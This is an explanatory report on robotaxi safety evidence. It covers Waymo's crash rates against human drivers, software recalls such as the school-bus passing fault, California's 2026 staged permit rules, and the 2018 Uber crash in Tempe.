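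Adjusting for empty cars shrinks Waymo's advantage without removing it. If crashes of empty Waymos had caused injuries as often as crashes of occupied ones, the IIHS data would show an injury rate about 66% below the human rate, compared with about 75% without the adjustment. Both figures are lower than the 81% that IIHS reported because they include crashes of unknown severity as injury crashes. Waymo replies that its air bags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and its air-bag results are at least as good as its injury results.

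Empty cars also add traffic, which a crash rate per mile does not measure. Whether robotaxis reduce the total number of crashes depends on how many miles they drive for each human-driven mile they replace. With an injury rate 82% lower, they would have to drive more than 5.6 miles for each human mile replaced before injury crashes increased. If the passenger would otherwise have walked or taken a train, even the first mile adds some risk of a crash. Waymo is wrong to base its calculation on total driving when it argues that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes.

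Abrupt braking could be one reason other drivers often run into the back of Waymo's cars. In the IIHS study's two-vehicle rear-end crashes, other drivers hit a Waymo 13 times, and a Waymo hit the vehicle ahead twice. But per mile, Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often than cars driven by humans, with a confidence interval that just includes no difference. Rear-end crashes have fallen less than other types, so they now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

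Jang compared how often a car hits the one ahead with how often it is hit from behind. For human drivers the ratio is 1, because every two-car rear-end crash has one vehicle in each role. For driverless cars it was 0.12, meaning they hit the car ahead about once for every eight times they were hit from behind. If abrupt braking caused other drivers to hit these cars more often, the ratio would make them look safer than they are.

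Jang found no sign that self-driving cars are rear-ended because they brake suddenly, since 52% of those in rear-end crashes were stationary at impact, compared with 65% of human-driven cars. This is weak evidence, because a car that brakes suddenly may still be moving when the driver behind hits it. The braking data that California now collects from test cars would be better.

The average human driver may also be too easy a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. IIHS points out that beating this average doesn't make a car "safe". A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be useful, but nobody records how many miles they drive, so researchers have tried to estimate their crash rate from studies that film ordinary people driving.

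To illustrate a stricter standard with invented numbers, suppose impaired and distracted driving accounts for 10% of miles and half of all crashes. The remaining drivers would then crash at 0.5/0.9, or 56%, of the average rate. Waymo's rate was 32% of the average, so it would be about 43% lower than the rate for these better drivers, compared with 68% lower than the average. For someone who would otherwise ride with a drunk driver, the comparison with the average understates the benefit.

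The evidence on deaths is much weaker because fatal crashes are rare. Waymo's figure for serious injuries and deaths combined is more informative, though it leaves out crashes for which the company has not yet obtained a police report. Even if three more crashes doubled the current total, Waymo's rate would still be about 90% below the human benchmark.

Waymo has also simulated how its software would have handled real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they come from the company's own simulation, which can't reveal kinds of fatal mistake that a human driver would not make. Quartz (2026) reported that analysts considered Waymo's data limited because catastrophic crashes are rare and because the data cover only urban roads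 that the company has already mapped.

### Why the result covers only Waymo

IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies publish too little mileage data. Chen and Shladover (2024) did have early mileage data for both Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, they found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's.

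Cruise's and Waymo's crashes also differed in type. T-bone collisions, in which the front of one vehicle hits the side of another, made up 29% of Cruise's 41 driverless police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study and 17% of Waymo's 64. The IIHS researchers thought the self-driving car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 22% of Cruise's crashes and 16% of Waymo's. The numbers are small, and the two companies drove at different times and in different places, but these results give no reason to assume that one company's record predicts another's. The RAVE checklist warns against generalizing from one manufacturer to others for any safety technology.

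Waymo's result may not apply to other companies that share its general approach, because they may use different sensors, software, maps and remote staff, and choose different streets. It may not apply to Waymo's own future services either. The IIHS study ended in 2024 and excluded freeways, so it can't show how safely Waymo's cars drive at 65 mph or in a city with regular snow.

Even with Waymo excluded, driverless cars in Jang's data were much more likely to get hit from behind than to hit the car ahead, with a ratio of 0.14 and a confidence interval of 0 to 0.45. This suggests they rarely run into the vehicle in front, but their overall crash rate could still be higher than that of human drivers.

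## From an incident to a software fix

Waymo's cars can crash less often than human drivers and still repeat the same mistake for months. A crash rate doesn't show whether a company finds and corrects such mistakes, but recall filings give some evidence. In a recall, a manufacturer formally corrects a safety defect and reports to NHTSA on the defect, the number of vehicles affected, the events that led to the recall and the remedy. For an ADS, the remedy is usually a software update, which the company has often installed in every car before filing the report. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) explains that the company's notice informed the public of an update, whereas most recalls tell owners that their cars need a repair.

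### The repair loop

A developer goes through roughly eight steps to repair a fault, and outsiders can see only some of them.

| Step | What the developer does | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notices an event through monitoring, a crash, a complaint or a news story | The event, if it left a crash report, a citation or a video |
| Reconstruct | Replays the car's sensor recordings and the software's decisions | Nothing |
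| Find the cause | Works out which part of the software went wrong, and why | A few sentences in a recall filing |
| Search | Looks through the fleet's records for similar events | Sometimes a total |
| Change | Rewrites code, retrains a model or corrects a map | A general description |
| Test | Reruns the old events, variations on them and unrelated driving | A statement that the company tested the fix |
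| Release | Sends the update to the fleet, often in batches | Dates and the number of vehicles |
| Check in use | Counts whether the mistake happens again | Little, unless outsiders do their own counting |

Waymo's filings show who makes decisions but contain much less about the engineering. A Field Safety Committee reviews events and can restrict driving or order an urgent update, and a Safety Board decides whether to conduct a recall. In all six Waymo recalls described below, the company left the form's cause field blank or marked it "not reported", though it explained some of the faults under other headings.

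### Pony.ai's rounding error

Pony.ai reported the cause of its October 2021 crash in Fremont, California, in which nobody was hurt. Computers store many decimal numbers only approximately, so in the usual format 0.1 plus 0.2 comes to 0.30000000000000004. Two calculations of the same position can therefore differ by a meaningless amount. Pony.ai's diagnostic check failed to allow for this and shut down the automated driving system while the car was moving towards the median, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022).

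Pony.ai's engineers corrected the code that evening and updated all three affected cars the next day. NHTSA told the company in late February 2022 that it considered the fault a safety defect, and Pony.ai filed its public recall report on March 3, four months after the repair.

The crash exposed this fault, and the California DMV acted after receiving a report of it, according to the California State Assembly paper. The fault had been in the software since July 2021 and might have stayed hidden for much longer without a crash.

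Engineers can test this kind of repair convincingly by feeding the recorded numbers back into the corrected check and seeing whether it still raises an alarm. But Pony.ai described no change to what a moving car does when its ADS shuts down, so a false alarm from a different check might have sent the car into the median again.

### A towed pickup, a pole and a series of gates

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. Waymo's software wrongly predicted the pickup's path because the pickup stayed at an angle to the tow truck, and a Waymo hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later another Waymo with the same software fault hit the same pickup, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). Neither collision injured anyone.

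Waymo learned of the fault from the collisions. It told NHTSA about them four days later, a month before its routine report on minor crashes was due. Nine days after the collisions, it began installing a fix, which all 444 affected cars had by January 12, 2024. Waymo wrote that it had rigorously tested the fix but didn't say how. A convincing test would include pickups at other angles, swinging trailers and other things that don't move in the direction they point, such as a car sliding on ice.

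Another crash revealed the next fault in May 2024, when a Waymo pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole at low speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide: the map showed no hard road edge between the pole and the driving surface, the software gave the pole a low "damage score", the pole stood in the car's intended path, and there was nothing else nearby for the car to avoid. Waymo changed both the software and the map, so either change might prevent a crash if the other failed. It finished updating 672 cars 16 days after the crash.

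Collisions with gates and chains took far longer to fix. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 based on incident reports, citing seven such collisions, the earliest in December 2022. Waymo replied that its own safety processes had already identified the problem and that it was working on updates. It later told NHTSA about nine more collisions, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). Waymo began releasing the software it considers the remedy on November 7, 2024, and had installed it across the fleet by December 26, two years after the earliest collision NHTSA cited. It filed the recall in May 2025.

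The last of the 16 collisions happened on December 11, 2024, while Waymo was still rolling out the new software. The company didn't say whether that car had already received it. Waymo claimed that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but didn't give collision rates from before and after the update or describe its tests.

None of these collisions hurt anyone, and a regulator who read about a single robotaxi hitting a chain might reasonably have ignored it. The pattern appeared only across many minor reports. NHTSA's 2025 thresholds should still capture most collisions like these, because a company must report any property damage when its ADS vehicle strikes an object.

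### The school buses

When American school buses pick up or drop off children, they flash red lights and swing out a stop sign. Drivers must then stop and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for buses.

A Waymo software update had caused this. Waymo's cars already had a feature that made them get out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025 the company released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions, and it deployed the software broadly in mid-September. With the new method, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus. The older feature then made the car move, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

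Waymo's own monitoring detected the earliest event that the company later traced to this fault, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus on September 22 and then passed it. The same day in Atlanta, a Waymo stopped for a bus, then drove around its front, close to children getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that a news report of the Atlanta incident led the agency to open an investigation on October 17. NHTSA had no complaints or crash reports, but it thought similar earlier incidents were likely, partly because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

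The Austin Independent School District supplied much of the evidence, because its buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing them illegally. By late November it had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were traveling to and from school. In an email, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it would comply, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

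Waymo refused to suspend service. Koopman reports in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the company told an Austin television station its cars had far fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did. That is a reasonable argument against taking the cars off the road, since human drivers would replace some of them and also pass school buses. But it doesn't show that the cars were safe around school buses, because a low overall rate could hide a serious weakness there.

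By then Waymo had changed the software. Its engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in how often its cars passed school buses. On October 30 the Field Safety Committee decided on an urgent update outside the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between November 5 and 17. With the update, the cars would no longer prioritize clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on December 10. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed the updated cars did better than human drivers in these situations.

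The district's lawyer counted five more violations after Waymo had given assurances about its updates on November 5, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of the cars involved may not have received the new software yet. But the bus cameras also recorded violations after the December recall, Education Week (2026) reported.

The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one of them in detail. On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo approached a stopped bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five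 other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop.

The December remedy addressed a software error that wrongly moved the car out of the way. In January, the car stopped and requested help, and a person gave it the wrong answer. The software was also partly at fault, because a system that reliably recognized flashing lights and stop arms would not have needed help. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. It is also investigating the other Austin incidents, including one two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route. It began looking into a further violation on March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026).

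The violations probably had several causes from the start. Waymo's engineers had noticed "increased rates" of passing, which implies that its cars had sometimes passed buses before. Education Week reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 onwards, though Claims Journal gives six. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the Austin district's videos begin in the first week of classes in August. Any violation before the cars received the August software release must have had another cause.

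On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. The agency had found that most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix on November 17, 2025. The total number of incidents is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

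The remedy didn't end the violations, but it may still have made them less frequent. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the six school months after it. Most incidents would have come after the fix, even though the monthly number had halved. Outsiders can't calculate whether the rate fell without the incident dates and the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped bus.

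Waymo says it has had no citations for passing school buses since March 2026. That is encouraging, though schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or an officer catches it. NHTSA has not reached a finding in its query. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear until 2027 or later.

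### Floods and closed freeways

Waymo's remedies in 2026 included keeping cars away from conditions they couldn't handle. On April 20, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross. It slowed down but kept going. That same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict driving when and where the risk of flooding was high. The speed of the response suggests that Waymo found the event through its own monitoring, although NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) does not state how Waymo learned of it.

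That recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed in May. NHTSA (2026) told the company to submit an amended report describing the remedy. Narrowing the operational design domain is a sensible stopgap because a company can do it within hours. But it protects people only if the company can predict which roads will flood, and it doesn't improve the car's ability to stop at deep water.

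The freeway recall began with six cars in Phoenix that drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones on April 11 and 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of closures. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where crews were working. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these entries to software that failed to recognize the work zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. Better information about planned closures would not necessarily stop a car from steering between cones to avoid another hazard.

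Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 vehicles. Its new software recognizes work zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. The company also let remote assistants do more to help a car that enters a work zone. It began returning to freeways on June 25, but in November the California DMV barred it from the state's freeways because its cars had entered work zones. Waymo has not publicly explained how it found the April and May events. Its committee met within a day of the later events in each month, which again suggests its own monitoring found them.

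### How the faults came to light

The table separates how each company seems to have discovered a fault from how regulators heard about it.

| Fault | Collisions in the filing | How the company found it | How regulators heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai shutdown | 1 | The crash | A crash report |
| Towed pickup | 2 | The crashes | Waymo told NHTSA before its routine report was due |
| Utility pole | 1 | The crash | Not stated |
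| Gates and chains | 16 | Internal safety processes, according to Waymo | Incident reports, probably including mandatory crash reports |
| School buses | 0 | Field monitoring | A news report, then bus cameras |
| Flooded road | None mentioned | Probably its own monitoring | Not stated |
| Closed freeways | None mentioned | Probably its own monitoring | Not stated |

Crash reports are good at revealing faults that make a car hit something. One report was enough to reveal Pony.ai's fault, and a series of reports of minor crashes revealed the trouble with gates. Reports also arrive quickly when somebody is hurt. After a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026).

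But crash reports would have missed both the school-bus violations and the work-zone entries, in which nobody happened to be in the car's path.

Outside cameras recorded the incidents in Austin only because the district had installed them to catch human drivers. Few other places have anything similar. A road crew may see a robotaxi drive through its cones at night, but the crew usually has no camera on the lane and no obvious place to send a report. None of the seven cases clearly began with a complaint, though complaints prompted NHTSA's investigation of Cruise's hard braking.

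Seven cases can't show what share of all faults each channel finds. Six are Waymo's, although other companies have also filed recalls, including Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026) records an August 2026 software recall by Avride, another developer. More importantly, a fault nobody has noticed can't lead to a recall. The companies also wrote the accounts themselves, and Waymo looks better if it found the problem with gates before NHTSA asked. NHTSA could check such claims by requesting the dated internal records.

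### Why a fix may not hold

Pony.ai's engineers could point to the faulty lines of code. That is harder in a learned system, in which developers train a model on examples instead of writing every rule. If they retrain a model with recordings of stopped school buses, most filmed in daylight on wide streets, it may handle those streets well but fail when a tree hides half the bus or low sun washes out its lights. Waymo seems to have recognized this risk, since it told the Austin station that it had worked with the district to collect data on different light patterns and conditions.

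Retraining can also damage abilities unrelated to the fault, because the same internal numbers in a model contribute to many behaviours. Even without retraining, changing one part of the software can affect another. The school-bus fault appeared because a change to prediction triggered an older feature that had not caused this problem before. Engineers guard against this with regression tests, which rerun situations that the previous version handled correctly. Those tests would have caught the fault only if they included a car waiting long enough at a school bus to decide that it was in the way.

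A successful fix can also cause problems elsewhere. If Waymo's software gave every pole-like object a high damage score, the cars might brake hard for tall weeds. If a car stayed still too often near large vehicles with flashing lights, it might block a fire engine. A developer therefore has to measure needless stops and blocked vehicles as well as the original mistake.

Before release, the most useful evidence would come from incidents that the engineers did not use to develop the fix. For instance, they could set aside a third of the recorded bus encounters and test the finished software only on those. The test should also include the remote assistants. A company could mix bus clips for which it already knows the right answer into their ordinary requests and count how often the assistants answer wrongly.

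After releasing the fix, the company needs enough encounters to show that the mistake has become rare. The 3/m bound for crash-free miles also applies to encounters. Suppose the faulty software passed one in 500 stopped buses, and a regulator wants evidence that the new rate is below one in 5,000. The fleet would need 15,000 encounters in a row without a violation, which would take 50 school days at 300 stopped buses a day. A single violation would raise the requirement to nearly 24,000 encounters.

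Waymo filed its recall 23 days after it finished the update, a period that included at most 15 school days. At the same invented rate of 300 encounters a day, even no violations would have shown only that the cars passed fewer than one bus in 1,500. Waymo was right to install the fix before it had stronger evidence, because waiting would have left the known fault on the road. But a regulator could treat a remedy as provisional until the company reports how many encounters its cars have had and how many led to violations. School districts could check the violations against their own camera footage, which could also show how often human drivers pass the same buses.

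NHTSA plans to define "behavioral competencies" for self-driving cars, with tests to measure them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends, and its head wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements. A fixed test with one bus on one road would give them that certainty, but a company could tune its software to pass it. NHTSA would learn more if it varied the bus, the road and the lighting each time, and repeated the test after major software releases.

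## Permits that remove the human driver in stages

Recalls correct faults in cars already on public roads. California also tries to limit how much harm an unproven system can do by letting companies remove the human driver in three stages.

In the first stage, a test driver sits behind the wheel. In the second, the company tests with nobody in the driver's seat. It must monitor the cars remotely, tell local authorities where and when it will test, and give police and firefighters instructions for handling the vehicles. The public may ride during both testing stages, but only for free. The third stage is deployment, when a company can run a commercial service. A robotaxi company also needs the CPUC's permission to carry passengers. Only three companies have received a permit for driverless deployment, according to the California State Assembly paper.

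### What changed in April 2026

The 2018 rules had separate permits for these stages, and the 2026 rules added a minimum distance a company must drive before moving to the next stage. The testing and deployment requirements are in California DMV's *Orders to Adopt* for Articles 3.7 and 3.8 of the state's regulations, respectively. "Heavy" means a weight rating of at least 10,001 pounds, which includes most freight trucks.

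| | 2018 rules | 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with a test driver before driverless testing | No minimum | 50,000 (light) or 500,000 (heavy) |
| Driverless test miles before driverless deployment | No minimum | A further 50,000 (light) or 500,000 (heavy) |
| Test miles before expanding to new areas, road types or hours | No minimum | 25,000 (light) or 250,000 (heavy) |
| Safety case | Not required | Required for all three permits |
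| Heavy vehicles | Banned | Allowed, with exceptions such as hazardous loads |
| What the DMV can do about a problem | Suspend or revoke the permit | Also limit fleet size, area, road type, weather or hours, or require a person on board |

Official summaries differ on the second row. The California DMV announced that companies must complete the minimum "at each phase", but the Assembly paper mentions only one set of 50,000 miles for light vehicles, driven with a test driver. The regulation supports the DMV's version for driverless cars, which need 100,000 miles in total. Lawyers at the firm Covington read it the same way on their blog, Inside Global Tech. A Level 3 car always needs a person ready to take over, so it has no driverless stage and needs only the first 50,000 miles. Vehicles that can't exceed 25 mph need 10,000 miles per stage.

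Truck developers can drive up to 400,000 of each 500,000 miles outside California if they give the state the same data about those miles. This partly closes a gap in the old disengagement reports, which left out testing elsewhere.

### What 50,000 miles can show

Fifty thousand miles is very little driving. Waymo's fleet, which drives 4 million miles a week, covers that distance in about two hours. The table uses the Poisson model and the IIHS crash rates for human drivers to show how often a system would complete 50,000 miles without a crash of each type.

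| System's crash rate | No police-reported crash | No injury crash | No fatal crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 82% | 93% | 99.9% |
| Twice as high | 67% | 86% | 99.8% |
| Ten times as high | 13% | 47% | 99% |

At the human rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, a system would have an average of 0.2 crashes in 50,000 miles. A system as safe as a human driver would therefore usually have a clean record over that distance, but so would about one in eight systems that crashed ten times as often. If a regulator initially thought the two cases equally likely, a clean record should lower its estimate of the chance that the system was ten times worse from 50% to about 14%. The record is useful evidence, but hardly enough to justify putting hundreds of cars on the road.

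The first 50,000 miles show even less about the software, because a test driver is there to prevent crashes. Suppose test drivers prevent nine in ten of the crashes that a system would otherwise have. A system ten times worse than a human driver would then crash at the human rate and have an 82% chance of completing those miles without a crash. Only the second 50,000 miles test the car without that protection.

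The 50,000-mile minimum is much better at revealing common faults. If a car gets stuck once every 10,000 miles on average, there is a 99% chance that it will do so at least once in 50,000. Companies must also report recent hard braking in their applications, along with either system failures or immobilizations, depending on the stage. But conditions that are uncommon within the operational design domain get little testing. If 2% of the 50,000 miles are in heavy rain, the company will have driven only 1,000 miles in it.

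The 500,000-mile minimum for trucks is more demanding. Assuming the same human crash rate, which is only a rough guide to trucks, a human-level system would average two crashes over that distance. A system that crashes twice as often would average four, but would still have two or fewer about 23% of the time.

The rules set no maximum number of crashes for either kind of vehicle. To deploy, a company must satisfy the DMV through its testing that the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". The rules don't define an unreasonable risk, as Inside Global Tech points out.

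### What the safety case has to carry

Since the mileage can't show that a system is safe, that judgment depends mostly on the safety case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) explains how engineers build one from claims, arguments and evidence. The main claim, such as "the system is adequately safe", is too vague to test, so they divide it into narrower claims until evidence can support or refute each one. They must also justify each step, for example by showing that the narrower claims together cover everything in the broader one.

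For a robotaxi, one narrow claim might be that the car stays stopped for a school bus until the bus turns off its red lights. The evidence might be 1,000 simulated encounters without a violation. The argument also needs the claim that the simulated buses resemble the ones the car will meet.

Bloomfield and colleagues use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt a claim, and distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a video of the car passing a bus. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for the claim without showing that it is false. For instance, every simulated bus may have stopped for less than 20 seconds, or the test may have left out the remote assistant who sometimes tells the car whether the bus's signals are on. Engineers can strengthen the case by looking for defeaters before an accident reveals them.

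California requires companies to cover 14 topics, including testing, maintenance, remote staff and how they investigate incidents. They must also describe evidence about cybersecurity, daily operations, risks specific to machine learning, component failures, and harm that can occur when nothing has broken. Some topics, including remote staff and interactions with first responders, apply only once a company wants to remove the test driver or deploy.

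The California DMV asks for a description of the safety case because the full evidence may be long and highly technical. It doesn't prescribe a single standard, since none covers the whole field. Both choices are reasonable, but they make weak evidence harder to spot in a well-written description. The DMV can request more information and consult outside experts, so the risk of missing weak evidence depends largely on how often it does.

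San Francisco objected to this approach in December 2025, when the rules were still a draft. The city predicted that every applicant would say its cars interacted safely with first responders, but police and traffic officers kept reporting that self-driving cars pulled around them as the officers tried to close a lane. During motorcades, police had to park a motorcycle in front of each self-driving car to keep it still. These reports are rebutting defeaters, meaning evidence against a safety claim, but a company writing its own safety case may not know about them or leave them out. The DMV could ask cities for such evidence before it approves an application.

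A safety case can also go out of date. The DMV proposed making companies report important changes to their safety cases within ten business days, but dropped the idea after companies called it unclear and burdensome. Testing permits last two years, and companies must submit a safety case to renew them. Deployment permits don't expire, so a company that never expands might not have to submit another safety case unless the DMV asks.

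Companies don't have to submit a new application when they change only their software. The California DMV records the software version when a company applies to test, but calls it only "a marker in time". A company could therefore pass the mileage minimum with one version and carry passengers with another. The DMV shouldn't require approval for every update, because that would delay urgent repairs, but it could require a revised safety case after major changes. One example is a new method of predicting what other road users will do, a change that contributed to Waymo's school-bus violations.

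### The test driver in Tempe

In the first stage, much of the safety case depends on the test driver noticing a danger and acting in time. The driver of an Uber test car failed to do so in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018, and the car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road away from a crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed what the car's software did.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
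|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, but did not expect her to enter the car's path |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognized the danger and began a one-second pause before acting |
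| 0.2 | Ended the pause, sounded an alert and began to slow the car |
| 0.02 | Switched off when the test driver took the steering wheel |

The software detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop. The car was about 110 metres away, travelling at 44 mph, and could have stopped in about 28 metres by braking at 7 m/s². But each time the software reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path, so it treated her as a series of new objects, several of them stationary. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

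Uber had added the one-second pause to prevent needless hard braking when the software raised a false alarm. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as it detected the danger, it would have hit her at roughly 17 mph instead of 39, ignoring the short time brakes take to build up force. Uber had also turned off the car's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking while the ADS was driving. It relied on the test driver to make up for both choices.

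The test driver was streaming a television show on a phone. The driver looked down for about five seconds and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers ineffectively and doing too little about drivers' tendency to stop paying attention when automation usually works.

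Until about five months before the crash, Uber put two employees in each car. One watched the road, while the other mainly recorded what the system did. After Uber removed the second employee, the driver had to do some of the recording, and nobody else was in the car to notice if the driver looked at a phone. Uber filmed its drivers but rarely checked the footage.

Better software can make a test driver's job harder. A driver who averages 25 mph and has to take over once every 100 miles does so about twice in an eight-hour day. If the car needs help only once every 10,000 miles, the driver may go ten working weeks without taking over, and then have about two seconds to respond. A company shouldn't assume that its drivers are as alert in the second case. It could check by filming them, limiting their shifts and measuring how quickly they react to harmless test alerts.

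In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company had refused to apply for a testing permit, and Uber moved test cars to Arizona. Arizona did not review companies' safety plans before allowing tests with a driver, or require companies to report crashes or takeovers. The NTSB listed the state's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor in the crash that killed Herzberg. Reports alone might not have prevented it, because a count of takeovers would not have revealed the one-second pause or the phone. A reviewer who asked what would happen if the test driver looked away might have found both weaknesses.

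California now requires a safety case even for testing with a driver, which should let its reviewers ask that question. Companies must also match each test driver's training to how mature the software is, and teach drivers to recover from dangerous situations. But the rules for test drivers don't require a second person or a camera that detects inattention. Companies must explain how they will reduce fatigue among remote drivers, but not among test drivers. Only test drivers of heavy vehicles have a legal limit on working hours.

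### Cruise's August 2023 expansion

Cruise also introduced its driverless service in stages. In June 2022 it started charging for rides in part of San Francisco, only late at night and not in heavy rain. On August 10, 2023, despite the incidents the city had been logging, the CPUC allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

Within days, Cruise's cars had blocked emergency crews and stopped at intersections, and one had collided with a fire truck. The California DMV's only formal options were to suspend or revoke Cruise's permit. The section headings in the DMV's older *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* also list suspension and revocation but no lesser restriction. The DMV instead persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

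Halving the fleet roughly halved how often the public encountered these cars, which made a crash less likely on any given day, but each car was as likely to fail as before. About six weeks later, one of the remaining cars dragged a pedestrian because its software still had a faulty response to a collision.

Waymo received the same approval on the same day, and the DMV did not halve its fleet. So the CPUC gave permission to expand both to a company that was ready and to one that wasn't. It could have approved a few hours or districts at a time and made each further step depend on how often the cars blocked traffic or emergency crews.

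The DMV can now impose such limits itself, and can do so immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before it can finish investigating. Kelety reported that the department applied this term to Waymo's cars in November 2026, when it barred them from the state's freeways. Under the 2018 rules, it would have had to suspend the whole permit or negotiate, as it did with Cruise. To have a restriction lifted, a company must submit data on how it has corrected the problem, but the rules set no minimum amount of driving or testing.

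Adding cars still gets less scrutiny than entering a new area. A company with a deployment permit must apply again to change its level of automation, road types, area, hours or vehicle model, to remove a restriction, or to raise its top speed by more than 15 mph. It does not have to apply again to add cars, so it could go from 100 to 1,000 of the same model without driving another test mile. But a larger fleet can overwhelm remote staff and block more streets at once. Before each large increase, the DMV could require a company to show that its staff can cope if many cars need help at the same time.

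### Waymo's sequence of cities and roads

Waymo expanded more slowly. In October 2020 it opened its driverless service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs, where the streets are wide and the weather is usually dry. It began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in August 2023, opened to everyone in Los Angeles in November 2024 and started service in Austin in March 2025. It did not offer freeway rides to the public until November 2025, five years after opening in Phoenix.

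This order let Waymo gain experience on easier streets before moving to harder ones. Cruise developed its service mainly in San Francisco, where a car meets more difficult situations per mile. That can speed up learning, but it exposes more people to an immature system. Waymo's better record doesn't prove that the order made the difference, because the companies also differed in software, staff and management.

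Experience on one type of road is also limited evidence of how cars will handle another. Waymo had driven more than 100 million driverless miles before it opened freeways to the public, almost all of them on other roads. Within six months, its cars were driving into closed freeway lanes. The earlier miles were good evidence about city streets but included few freeway work zones. California's 25,000-mile minimum for a new road type would not fill that gap, since 20 cars at 60 mph could cover the distance in under a day. A count of the work zones, school buses or flooded roads the cars had handled would be more informative than total miles.

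### The cost of waiting

About 40,000 people die on US roads each year, so delaying a system safer than human drivers leads to more deaths. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared allowing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were nearly perfect. In most of their scenarios the earlier start saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades, partly because developers would use what they learned from cars on the road to improve the software. The conclusion depends on the cars being at least somewhat safer than human drivers at the start and continuing to improve.

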